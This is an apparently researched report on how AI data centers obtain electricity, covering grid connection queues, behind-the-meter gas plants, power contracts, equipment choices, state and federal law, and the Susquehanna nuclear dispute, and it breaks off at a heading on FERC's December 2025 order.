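# Behind-the-Meter Power and Foreign Siting for AI Data Centers

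## How a data center gets electricity and what the contracts mean

New data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) use electricity on the scale of heavy industry. A campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, should draw about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 megawatts (MW), at full load. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, compares that with the peak demand of 313,000 median American family homes.

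The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects that to roughly double to 950 TWh by 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and projects 649 TWh in 2030. It bases its estimate on shipments of servers and chips and the power each machine draws. Other US estimates are higher. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* cites a think tank's figure of 256 TWh, and Canary Media reported nearly 313 TWh for 2025. The different years may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

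AI companies want more electricity without waiting for a grid connection, and they have two main ways to get it. One is to contract for generation on the data center's side of the utility meter, called behind-the-meter (BTM) power. The other is to put the computers in a country with spare power, such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates. "Offshore" here means that the site is in a different country from the company that uses it.

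### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity leaving a power plant first passes through a transformer that raises its voltage, because high-voltage power loses less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry it to a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage. The meter sits where the customer's wires meet the grid's and measures the electricity that passes between them.

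*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the losses along the rest of the route. Wiring and transformers inside the campus lose 2–3 percent of the energy. The uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and converters that carries the load through a brief interruption, loses another 2–4 percent. Power supplies in each server rack lose 4–6 percent, and small regulators on the circuit boards lose 8–12 percent as they lower the voltage to what the chip needs, which is less than one volt. After these losses are compounded, 77–85 percent of the electricity sent to the chips reaches them.

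Cooling takes a further share of the electricity. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, a sixth of the electricity never reaches the computing equipment. PUE counts losses in the racks and on the boards as computing energy, so a site with a low PUE can still waste a fair amount of power close to the chip.

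### What a gigawatt refers to

Announcements of data centers usually come in gigawatts, and companies are not consistent about which gigawatts they mean.

A site with 1,000 MW of IT capacity, the power available to its computing equipment, draws about 1,200 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2. If the site runs on its own gas plant, the plant has to be larger than that, because generators break down and need maintenance and because AI computing makes demand swing sharply. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas supply requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the demand it serves. The plant's nameplate rating, the most that all its generators could produce together, would therefore be between 1,560 and 2,040 MW.

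Real projects show the same spread. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, describe an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. That makes at least 2.1 GW of nameplate capacity. (The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this industry and has been favorable to on-site power for some time.)

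A grid connection's rating is the most power that a site has asked the utility to stand ready to deliver. Smith and colleagues think data centers use only about half of that on average, though they say the figure is poorly documented. Their 649 TWh for 2030 equals an average draw of 74 GW, which requires 148 GW of connections at 50 percent use. They also use "nameplate" to mean the computing load that a building can serve, while other writers may use it to mean the rating of a power plant.

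### Why a gigawatt site waits

Before a utility connects a customer of this size, engineers have to model how the new load would affect nearby lines, transformers and customers, both in ordinary hours and when another line or plant fails. Projects wait for these studies in an interconnection queue. The grid operator PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate power markets. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM proposed to study large customers and new generators together in a single one-year review. Construction would come after that review.

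Speculation makes the queues longer. *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an analysis by the investment site Nexithon Technologies, reports that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, held requests for 293 GW of data centers at the end of September 2026, though its system had never carried more than 33.3 GW. Most of those data centers will surely never be built. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a developer could until recently file a credible request for a gigawatt with a few million dollars at most, then resell the site at a profit. Texas now sorts large requests before it studies them. Oncor put forward 45 GW, which the state's grid operator, ERCOT, accepted conditionally. An audit planned for December 2026 is to check whether the developers told the truth.

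Construction can then take years. Orrick's *Powering Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's guide, reports transmission delays of up to a decade in some places. Transformers and switchgear are in short supply, and Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) adds a lack of skilled workers and opposition from local residents. Holbrook and colleagues say a new power plant can easily take more than five years, and that many gas turbines have no open delivery slots until after 2030. Generators also have to queue for a grid connection. Mughees and colleagues report that about 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were seeking one in the US at the end of 2025. Developers have built only 13 percent of the capacity that joined the queue between 2000 and 2020, according to a Berkeley Lab count cited by Nexithon Technologies.

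Data centers' reliability requirements lengthen this process. The industry standard is "five nines", or 99.999 percent availability, which Orrick equates to about five minutes of downtime a year. A customer with that standard wants firm service, which the utility guarantees even in the worst hour of the year. Non-firm service, which the grid operator may cut when power is short, puts less strain on the network. The IEA recommends it as a way to connect sites sooner, and in December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create non-firm options for some data centers that share a site with a power plant.

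In an energy shortage, power plants cannot generate enough electricity, whereas in a connection shortage they can, but the wires and transformers at a given place cannot deliver it. Gillett holds that America's problem is a connection shortage, because the country has the electricity but struggles to get it where data centers need it. Mughees and colleagues explain that a state may have surplus generation while a particular connection point has no room, because the limits there depend on the lines, the transformers and how well the local grid holds its voltage when a large load switches on or off.

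Building more power plants elsewhere on the grid does little for a customer behind a full substation. A plant beside the data center can help, and so can moving the data center to a place with enough energy and wires, at home or abroad. At gigawatt scale, though, generation can be short as well as wires. A grid can have spare power in nearly every hour and still lack the plants to supply another gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of the year. Holbrook and colleagues argue that a new site of that size in the United States now needs about a gigawatt of new generation. If they are right, grid-connected and off-grid data centers are competing for some of the same turbines.

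### The meter and the four ways to connect

Everything on the grid's side of the meter, including the public power plants, transmission lines and substations, is "front of the meter". Everything on the customer's side, including any generators and batteries on the site, is "behind the meter". The industry uses "behind the meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" almost interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. Sorting sites by how they connect, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest, works better.

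| Connection | What supplies the computers in normal running | What the grid connection does |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The public grid; on-site generators are for emergencies | Carries the whole load |
| Grid-parallel | Local plant and grid together, in any proportion | Brings power in; may also take surplus out |
| Export-only | Local plant | Takes surplus out, but may not bring power in for the data center |
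| Off-grid | Local plant | There is no working connection |

An export-only site is still electrically connected to the grid through its power plant, so it shares the grid's frequency, and the other machines spinning on the network help steady its power. An off-grid site has to steady its own power.

"Islanded" describes how a site is operating at a given moment. A grid-connected data center is islanded when it opens its breaker and runs on its own generators, and it can close the breaker an hour later. "Co-located load" describes where a data center connects, which is on the generator's side of the generator's own grid connection. In Freestone County, Texas, for example, a 760 MW data center is to connect this way to a 1,099 MW gas plant.

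Sites also change type over time. Many developers plan to use on-site generation as bridge power, running on it until the utility connects them and then keeping it as backup. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis. Others plan to keep the on-site plant as their main supply and use the grid as a reserve. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects whose developers expect two or three nines of availability when islanded and one more nine after they connect to the grid. Two nines (99%) allow more than 87 hours of downtime a year, and three (99.9%) allow almost nine hours.

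Grid-parallel is the broadest of the four types, and the label alone gives little indication of how far a site depends on the grid. That depends on the size of the local plant and the import limit. Holbrook and colleagues describe two versions of a data center that needs 1,000 MW and may import up to 1,000 MW. In the first, 250 MW of local generation lowers the electricity bill, but the utility still has to build a connection for the full load. In the second, a 1,200 MW local plant can run everything, and the grid can take over completely if the plant fails, but the owner has to obtain both a full-sized plant and a full-sized connection.

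The version that suits a company in a hurry has 1,200 MW of local plant and an import limit of 250 MW. The utility now has to find room for a quarter of the load. In exchange, the site carries a risk that simple subtraction brings out:

1,000 MW of demand − 250 MW of permitted imports = 750 MW from local sources

If the whole plant fails at full load, the operator must immediately replace at least 750 MW with batteries or backup generators, or shut down that much computing. The plant can lose 200 MW and still power the site without the grid, or 450 MW if the site imports as much as it is allowed. The main risk is a fault that takes out most of the generators together, such as a break in the gas supply. Texas has a formal category for sites that use local generation to reduce the grid capacity they need.

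### Who owns the plant and who carries the risk

Contracts, not the physical connection, determine who pays when gas gets expensive or an engine breaks down. The best known is the power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a generator's output on agreed terms. The name covers arrangements that have very little in common; for example, the generator may be next to the data center or a thousand miles away.

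| Contract | Owner of the plant | Fuel risk | Outage risk | Does it shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PPA, on site | Usually the supplier | Supplier obtains the fuel; the buyer often pays its cost | Supplier owes damages up to a cap; the buyer bears the rest | It can, if plant and fuel arrive before the grid does |
| Energy services agreement | Supplier or its project company | Varies with the contract | Supplier guarantees capacity and uptime, usually with a cap on damages | It can, on the same condition |
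| Physical PPA over the grid | Independent generator | Generator, unless the price follows fuel costs | Seller may owe penalties; the grid keeps supplying the site | No |
| Virtual PPA | Independent generator | No direct fuel risk for the buyer, but exposure to market prices | The buyer's ordinary supplier keeps supplying the site | No |

A company can also own the power plant itself, as xAI did at its second Memphis site, in which case it bears every risk in the table.

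Williams Field Services Group's *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026) is an on-site PPA covering a gas plant for a data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah. Meta is the buyer's guarantor. Williams, a pipeline company, designs, builds, owns and runs the plant and is responsible for obtaining the gas. The buyer pays monthly charges for demand, fixed operation and maintenance, gas reservation, fuel, and variable operation and maintenance. The buyer therefore bears at least most of the cost of the gas.

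Williams also guarantees start dates four months after the anticipated ones and owes a fixed sum for each day of delay beyond them, up to a maximum. Once the plant runs, Williams must make a set percentage of the committed capacity available. The agreement distinguishes committed capacity, which Williams has promised, from installed capacity, the nameplate total of the generators it installs. Power that Williams could have supplied but the buyer chose not to take counts toward the required percentage, so the buyer is paying for readiness as well as energy. The public version of the agreement omits the amounts.

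Despite its different title, this is close to an energy services agreement, in which a supplier owns and runs the on-site plant and sells guaranteed capacity and uptime. Such agreements predate the AI boom. Under Bloom Energy's *Purchase, Use and Maintenance Agreement* (2019), a separate project company bought fuel cells and served customers under energy services agreements. Suppliers such as VoltaGrid now offer something similar with gas engines. *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025) lists natural gas, solar panels, batteries, fuel cells and combinations of these as options for on-site power.

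How much risk the supplier actually takes depends on how the contract defines its terms. *Contracting for Delivery Certainty in Data Center Power* (2026), by Seyfarth, another law firm, warns of "risk drift", in which vague wording about what counts as an outage, or a long list of excused events, passes the risk back to the customer. It recommends objective tests before the plant counts as finished, damages that grow with the shortfall, and step-in rights, which let the customer take over if the supplier fails. Even a well-drafted contract normally caps the damages, and a capped payment is unlikely to cover what a hall of idle AI chips costs its owner.

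Some developers sell a finished building with its power plant in one deal. In other cases the tenant signs separate contracts for the building and the power, and may have to pay for one even if the other isn't ready. Utilities seldom accept heavy penalties for late connection. Holbrook and colleagues count this as one reason on-site supply appeals to companies that would lose more money from a year's delay than a power plant costs.

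A physical PPA can also run over the public grid. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says such contracts for renewable power usually last 10 to 20 years and require the buyer and generator to be in the same power market. Who bears the price risk depends on where the electricity changes hands. Perkins Coie's *Powering the Cloud* (2025) explains that a buyer that takes the power at the generator's own connection point bears the market risk from there on. If they settle at a regional trading hub, the seller has to get the power to the hub first, and prices at the two places can differ. Either way, the data center still needs its own grid connection. The contract may help pay for a new wind farm or reactor, which could eventually ease a shortage of generation, but it doesn't add capacity at the local substation.

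A virtual PPA is a financial swap of a fixed electricity price for the changing market price. Suppose a data center company and a wind developer agree on $50 per megawatt-hour. In an hour when the market price is $40, the company pays the developer the $10 difference. When the market price is $65, the developer pays the company $15. The developer gets a steady income that it can borrow against, and the company gets some protection against high prices, usually along with certificates for the renewable power. The contract delivers no electricity to the company, which, as EPA points out, has to buy its power separately.

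Most of the corporate PPAs that make the news are these last two types, with the generator in front of the meter. Such a deal does not get a building power any sooner. A company can buy enough wind power to match a data center's annual use and still be waiting for capacity at the substation.

A power plant that a utility builds because of one data center may still be an ordinary grid plant. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building gas plants to power Meta's Hyperion campus, and a new 13-mile pipeline will feed them. Entergy buys the pipeline capacity, and Hyperion gets its electricity over the grid as a very large utility customer.

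## The case for building the power plant at the data center

Companies that build their own power plants mostly accept that the electricity will cost more than a utility's, but they argue that the extra cost is small compared with what they lose while a finished building waits for power. Many developers and AI labs agree, and Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have made the argument at the greatest length. The arithmetic mostly supports them, though it depends a good deal on whose money one counts.

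### What a year of waiting costs

A company that owns AI chips and rents them out takes in about $10–12 million a year per megawatt, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an earlier SemiAnalysis study by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025). At least one large contract fits that range. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in Vineland, New Jersey, from Nebius, a neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips and data center space). That comes to $11.6 million per MW a year, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center and power projects.

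At that price, 1 GW rents for $11.6 billion a year. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an islanded site with 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion, so rent equal to the whole cost of the plant comes in within about five months:

$5 billion ÷ $11.6 billion a year = 0.43 years

The $5 billion may be too low. In December 2026, the power company Vistra and two partners announced a gas plant for a data center near Midland, Texas. Power Online's *Vistra, Diamondback Energy, And Helix Digital Infrastructure Announce Partnership* puts the cost of the first phase at about $2.3 billion for 486 MW of gas generators and some energy storage, or $4.7 million per MW of generators. A site with 1 GW of IT capacity needs 1,560–2,040 MW of generators to keep the IEA's recommended margin, which would cost $7.4–9.7 billion at Vistra's price. This is probably near the top of the range,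 because the $2.3 billion may cover more than the power plant, but even a $10 billion plant costs less than a year's rent.

The cost of a delay depends on whether the company has already bought the chips. If it has, it loses nearly all the rent while they sit in storage and go out of date. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described this problem in November 2025, when he spoke of chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". A company that can put off buying the chips loses much less, only the profit left from the rent after paying for chips, building and staff. If that profit is a quarter of the rent, a year's delay costs $2.9 billion per GW.

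Holbrook and colleagues also estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from inference (running a trained model for customers), at gross margins above 90 percent. On that basis, the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. But the $100 billion is what customers pay an AI lab, while the $10–12 billion in annual rent is what the lab pays to use the chips. The two figures are consistent, because a 90 percent margin on $100 billion leaves $10 billion for costs, about one year's rent.

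The larger figure can apply only to chips that are serving paying customers. Labs also use many chips for training and research, which bring in no revenue directly. Rent is the right measure of what a delay costs a developer or a neocloud, but a lab with more customers than it can serve loses more than the rent, possibly far more.

### What the electricity costs

The price of on-site power consists of a yearly capital charge plus the cost of gas and maintenance. Suppose a site with 1 GW of IT capacity draws 1,200 MW at full load and averages 80 percent of that, or about 8.4 million MWh a year. If the plant costs $5 billion and its owner wants to recover that over 15 years (the length of Vistra's contract) with a 10 percent return, the capital charge is $657 million a year, or $78 per MWh.

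The cost of the gas depends on the heat rate, the fuel a generator burns per unit of electricity. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas campus with a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. That implies a heat rate of roughly 8,600 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. If gas costs $4 per million Btu, fuel costs $34 per MWh. The table adds an assumed $10 per MWh for maintenance and compares the total with an assumed grid price of $80 per MWh, including delivery.

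| | $5 billion plant, used for 15 years | $10 billion plant, used for 15 years | $5 billion plant, used for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, per MWh | $78 | $156 | $239 |
| Gas, per MWh | $34 | $34 | $34 |
| Maintenance, per MWh | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total, per MWh | $122 | $200 | $283 |
| Extra cost over grid power, per year | $0.35 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| The same, in days of rent | 11 | 32 | 54 |

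On these assumptions, on-site power costs about 50 percent more than grid power, and the difference equals eleven days' rent a year. Fuel efficiency hardly matters. The best gas plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, while the engines in this example turn about 40 percent. The extra gas they burn costs the site around $100 million a year, or three days' rent. If the price of gas doubled, the site's costs would rise by another nine days' rent.

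A contract that Nebius signed in May 2026 suggests real prices may be higher than $122 per MWh. Bloom Energy agreed to supply 328 MW of fuel cells, of which it guarantees about 250 MW, for up to $2.6 billion in service fees over ten years. If the whole sum pays for those 250 MW and they run constantly, the fee is $119 per MWh, probably excluding the cost of gas.

The argument is weaker when the wait for the grid is short and the on-site plant is permanent. At the same 10 percent rate, paying an extra $0.35 billion a year for 15 years equals paying about $2.7 billion today. That is nearly as much as the $2.9 billion that a year's delay costs a company that can put off buying its chips, so such a company would do about as well to wait. A company that already has its chips, or that faces a four-year wait for a grid connection, should build the plant.

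A company can also avoid most of those 15 years by treating the plant as bridge power. The last column of the table shows the cost per megawatt-hour if the company must recover all its costs over three years of use. That calculation assumes that the machines are worthless afterwards, which would rarely be true. The company can keep them as backup instead of buying diesel generators, and it may also be able to sell them. Gas turbines are so scarce that Holbrook and colleagues found a delivery slot that sold for 16 percent above the turbine's fixed price, or 46 percent above with all costs included.

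Bridge power suits training AI models particularly well. Pandey and colleagues say that on-site power usually costs more mainly because it needs spare generators to match the grid's reliability. A training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, but an outage immediately disrupts a service with live users. A site that only trains models at first can therefore operate with fewer spare generators, then add live services once it has a grid connection.

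### The machines

The cheapest electricity would come from heavy-duty turbines in a combined cycle, in which the hot exhaust of a gas turbine boils water to drive a steam turbine. Utilities want the same turbines and have ordered them years ahead. Thomas found only one behind-the-meter project that plans to use them. The other developers are buying smaller equipment that a utility would not normally choose for constant use.

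| Equipment | Size of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Wait for delivery, late 2025 | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | About 400 MW | Over 60% | Until 2028–2029 or later | 2–2.5 years |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | About 33–40% | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | About 33–40% | 12–36 months | Weeks, for small units |
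| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | About 40% | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for large units |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | About 49–57% | Limited by Bloom's output | Weeks |

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine that drives a generator. It can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes, so it can later serve as backup. Industrial turbines are simpler and cheaper to maintain but take about 20 minutes to start. Both cost roughly $1,500–2,000 per kilowatt, including installation. Waits for turbines have grown much longer since Pandey and colleagues collected these figures.

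The shortage has brought in unlikely suppliers. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as 50 MW generators. Boom Supersonic, which is trying to build a supersonic airliner, sold 29 turbines to the data center developer Crusoe for $1.25 billion before it had delivered a power generator.

Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines, and have taken over much of the market because utilities buy few of them. They cost about the same as the turbines and waste less fuel at partial load, but a large site needs many of them. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines would need 400 working units plus spares, about 500 in total, and that if each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff would have to do about 40 services a week.

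Small units make it cheaper to keep spares. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a site that needs 200 MW can install 26 engines of 11 MW each and run 23 of them at about 80 percent of capacity. If one fails, the others raise their output slightly. The remaining three can be serviced or held in reserve. A site that relies on one 400 MW turbine loses all its generation when the turbine stops, so it may need a second power plant.

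Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little of the other air pollution that holds up permits, and crews can install them within weeks. They cost $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as engines, and the cell stacks wear out after five or six years. Bloom makes nearly all of them. Thomas reports that Bloom could produce 1 GW a year in mid-2026 and planned to reach 2 GW by the end of the year, and Oracle alone has arranged to take up to 2.8 GW.

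Most gas-powered sites add batteries, mainly because AI computing's power demand changes faster than any gas generator can follow. At xAI's Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Liberty Energy's finance chief said in July 2026 that battery capacity at the company's data center clients averages half the gas capacity. The batteries typically hold at most two to four hours of power, so they can cover the loss of a few generators but not a long gas outage.

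Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier with a free production slot and a believable delivery date usually wins the order, almost regardless of the specifications. One of the plants that Williams is building for Meta in New Albany, Ohio, has 15 turbines of three different models and 15 piston engines, which suggests that availability mattered more than ease of maintenance.

### Who builds the plant and who signs

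An on-site plant costs billions, and suppliers want deposits long before it produces any power. Holbrook and colleagues describe the deadlock that follows. Lenders won't finance the plant until a creditworthy tenant has signed a long contract for the power. The tenant won't sign until the developer can show a credible design and start date, which requires having already paid for the equipment. Meanwhile, suppliers sell the equipment to other buyers. Companies have found three ways to break this deadlock.

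xAI simply built its own plants. At Colossus 1 it rented truck-mounted turbines from Solaris, an energy equipment company, and gas engines from VoltaGrid, and it had its first chips running about four months after work on the site began. For Colossus 2 an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials have since approved 41 permanent turbines with a total of 1.2 GW (over objections about how xAI had run the temporary ones). Holbrook and colleagues think xAI most likely paid with its shareholders' money. That removes the lenders from the problem, but few companies can or will do this, and even xAI rented its first machines.

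In the second arrangement, a developer supplies both the building and the power plant. Crusoe is the most prominent example. It ordered ten aeroderivative turbines in December 2024 and 19 more the following June, so it could offer tenants on-site power, which most developers could not. A Crusoe executive told Good (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that the Stargate campus in Abilene had approval for about 200 MW from the grid, while Oracle wanted 300 MW for the first two buildings. Crusoe installed ten turbines to make up the difference, and they are to serve as backup when more grid power arrives.

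Microsoft and Google have used the same arrangement on a larger scale. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity between January and early September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Well over 2 GW of that comes with leases from Crusoe and similar developers, and another 2.7 GW comes from a deal with the oil company Chevron. Google waited longer than its rivals but is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus Crusoe is developing in Armstrong County, Texas. It also plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, next to more than 1 GW of heavy turbines.

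These two companies are among the richest in the world and could build power plants themselves. They lease them instead, which suggests they would rather pay a developer to take on the construction risk. Such projects are expensive, commonly costing more than $20 million per MW to build with the power plant included.

In the third arrangement, the tenant signs one contract for the data center and another for the power. Holbrook and colleagues say that some of the Stargate sites that Oracle runs for OpenAI work this way. At the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage is developing the data center and VoltaGrid is installing the engines. In New Mexico, Oracle has turned to Bloom for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Together the two campuses support more than $150 billion of OpenAI's contracts with Oracle. Each supplier does the work it knows best, but Oracle bears the risk that one of them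 is late.

Meta has done something similar with buildings it owns, so a late plant would leave one of its own buildings empty. Williams is building two 200 MW plants for Meta in New Albany and a 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio. The Bowling Green plant is under a ten-year energy services agreement. In El Paso, Meta worked with the local utility to hire Enchanted Rock, which is to install 813 small generators totaling 366 MW. They will serve only Meta for the first five years, after which the utility may connect them to its network.

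Anthropic is relying on more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation for its main Texas campus. Google has agreed to backstop the project, which usually means promising to pay if the tenant can't, a promise that reassures lenders. Anthropic has also signed with Enchanted Rock for between 300 and 500 MW.

Energy-service suppliers make the second and third arrangements much easier, because the developer no longer has to buy or run the plant. VoltaGrid can truck compressed gas to a site until the pipeline is ready. Many of these firms, like Williams, come from the oil and gas business, and the oilfield contractor Halliburton has teamed up with VoltaGrid. An analyst at the bank Jefferies, quoted by Good, says such companies already use the same generators to power drilling sites, so they can sell the equipment at higher prices and on longer contracts.

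Vistra's project near Midland shows how such partners can break the deadlock by giving an AI lab a supplier with money and fuel and giving investors a tenant. Diamondback, an oil and gas producer, contributes the land and has committed the gas, and Helix, backed by the investment firm KKR, provides capital. The lab, which the partners do not name, signed for 15 years. Power should start in late 2027, and a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow from 2029.

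### Who may sell the power

State utility law usually doesn't restrict a data center that supplies itself with its own generators, as xAI does. Selling electricity to another company is more restricted. Many states require large customers to buy from the regulated utility, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. A private company that sells power to a data center next door may also count as a public utility, in which case state regulators may control its prices. VoltaGrid and Williams therefore need a state that allows private sales, or a deal that includes the local utility, as Meta's in El Paso does.

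Utah opened its market in 2025 with SB 132, which covers new customers that will need at least 100 MW within five years. Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load* explains that the utility has 90 days to determine whether it can serve such a customer without significant investment. If it can't, or if it and the customer can't agree, the customer may look for another supplier, whose plant may be on the grid or entirely separate from it.

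West Virginia took a different route the same year with HB 2014, which lets data centers operate in certified microgrid districts, where a local network supplies them independently of the grid that serves households. Ohio's HB 15 removed barriers for large customers that generate their own power or have an outside company do it. Ohio also bars its regulated utilities from owning power plants, which leaves more of the market to private suppliers.

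New Hampshire went furthest in freeing suppliers from regulation, but only for a narrow group that stays off the grid. Governor Kelly Ayotte signed HB 672 in August 2025, and The Dartmouth's *New energy law deregulates off-grid energy providers* (2025) reports that these suppliers can now sign contracts and build plants without oversight from the state's utility commission. The statute, in New Hampshire General Court's *TITLE XXXIV*, does not class them as public utilities, but it forbids them to connect to the existing grid, even for backup, or to cross a public road or the state border. The plant and its customers must therefore share what is in effect a single block of private land.

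Supporters of the law wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it would "let anyone build". Konidena, in *Can New Hampshire's HB 672 serve as a model for other states*, thinks that is still an open question. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has adopted the idea, but bills to encourage off-grid supply failed in Idaho, Oklahoma and Texas in 2025. Supporters of a Maryland bill told the legislature that the state was losing data centers to its neighbors because the grid took too long to connect them, but the bill had died by the end of the 2026 session (LegiScan, *MD SB26*, 2026).

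Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, or DATA Act, in January 2026. It would exempt off-grid suppliers from the Federal Power Act, including its rules on prices and reliability, if they are new and serve only new customers. Representative Nick Begich of Alaska proposed a companion bill in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). Cotton argues that off-grid supply would let the AI industry grow without raising other people's electricity bills.

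The DATA Act would probably change less than its supporters hope. State law is usually what prevents a private company from selling power to a data center, and the bill does not expressly override a utility's monopoly under that law. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that utilities would probably oppose the bill, and that any compromise with them would need approval state by state.

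The DATA Act and the New Hampshire law also don't suit the way most companies want to use on-site power. Under the DATA Act, a supplier loses its exemption when it connects to the grid, even if it only wants backup. That rules out bridge power of the kind Vistra plans near Midland. A supplier could start with the exemption and give it up on connection, but it would then have to meet all the federal rules at once, with a plant it had designed without them in mind. Utah's law is more useful to these companies because it lets them choose a private supplier and still use the grid.

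## The case for staying on the grid and paying for it

Grid operators, consumer advocates and many energy economists think most data centers should connect to the public grid and pay their full share of its costs. They argue that a shared network needs fewer spare power plants, and that most data centers with their own plants rely on the network anyway. An AI company that can spend $5 billion or more on its own power plant can also afford its full share of the grid's costs.

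A grid needs less spare capacity than on-site gas because its customers don't all reach their highest demand in the same hour and its power plants rarely fail together. PJM aims for roughly 20 percent more capacity than its expected peak demand, while the IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas needs 30 to 70 percent extra.

A data center beside a power plant may draw no electricity from the grid for months and still use the grid's services. The grid evens out small mismatches between the plant's output and the computers' demand, a service called regulation. It may also supply the site when the plant breaks down. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that FERC wants such sites to pay for regulation and for black start, the ability to restart power plants after a blackout. An off-grid site uses neither service, so this argument for charging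 does not apply to it.

### The dispute over Susquehanna

The argument over who pays reached a decisive point at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors total about 2.5 GW. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, developed a data center campus next door. In March 2024 it sold the campus to Amazon for $650 million and agreed to supply up to 960 MW directly from the plant, without sending the power across the public grid.

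Talen's connection agreement with PJM already allowed 300 MW of co-located load. In June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising the limit to 480 MW. Two utilities with large transmission networks in the region, Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), objected. They argued that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying transmission charges, and that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year in its place. Talen replied that the campus would not take power from the grid, so there was no cost to shift.

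The sum at stake was small for Amazon, at about $290,000 per MW a year, or 2.5 percent of the $11.6 million that Microsoft pays Nebius for a megawatt of computing. It was also small for the public, at about $2 a year for each person PJM serves if everyone shared it equally. But other owners of nuclear plants wanted similar deals, and the utilities feared that Susquehanna would set the terms for all of them.

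FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one because PJM had not shown why this plant needed terms different from the standard agreement. It did not decide whether the utilities were right about the costs. Willie Phillips, the chairman at the time, dissented, warning that the decision could hurt reliability and America's lead in AI. FERC denied a request to reconsider in April 2025, but the original 300 MW remained legal throughout.

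Two months later, Talen and Amazon replaced their deal with one twice as large. Talen will supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042, for about $18 billion in total. The companies planned to rewire the site in spring 2026 so that the reactors would send all their power to the grid. Amazon would then receive its supply over the wires of the local utility, PPL, and pay the usual transmission charges.

This settled the transmission question but not the shortage of generation. Susquehanna's reactors were already supplying the region, so Amazon's 1,920 MW adds demand without adding supply, whichever side of the meter it is on. Microsoft's September 2024 contract with Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants, does add supply. Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019. Constellation is restarting the reactor to send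 835 MW to the grid, while Microsoft's data centers remain ordinary grid customers.

Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation combines new and existing nuclear power. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, describes a 20-year contract for 890 MW of new output from upgrades to 11 reactors and a separate contract for 2,700 MW from the existing fleet. Only about a quarter of the power is new, and the last of that new output should arrive by the end of 2032.

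### What FERC ordered in December 2025

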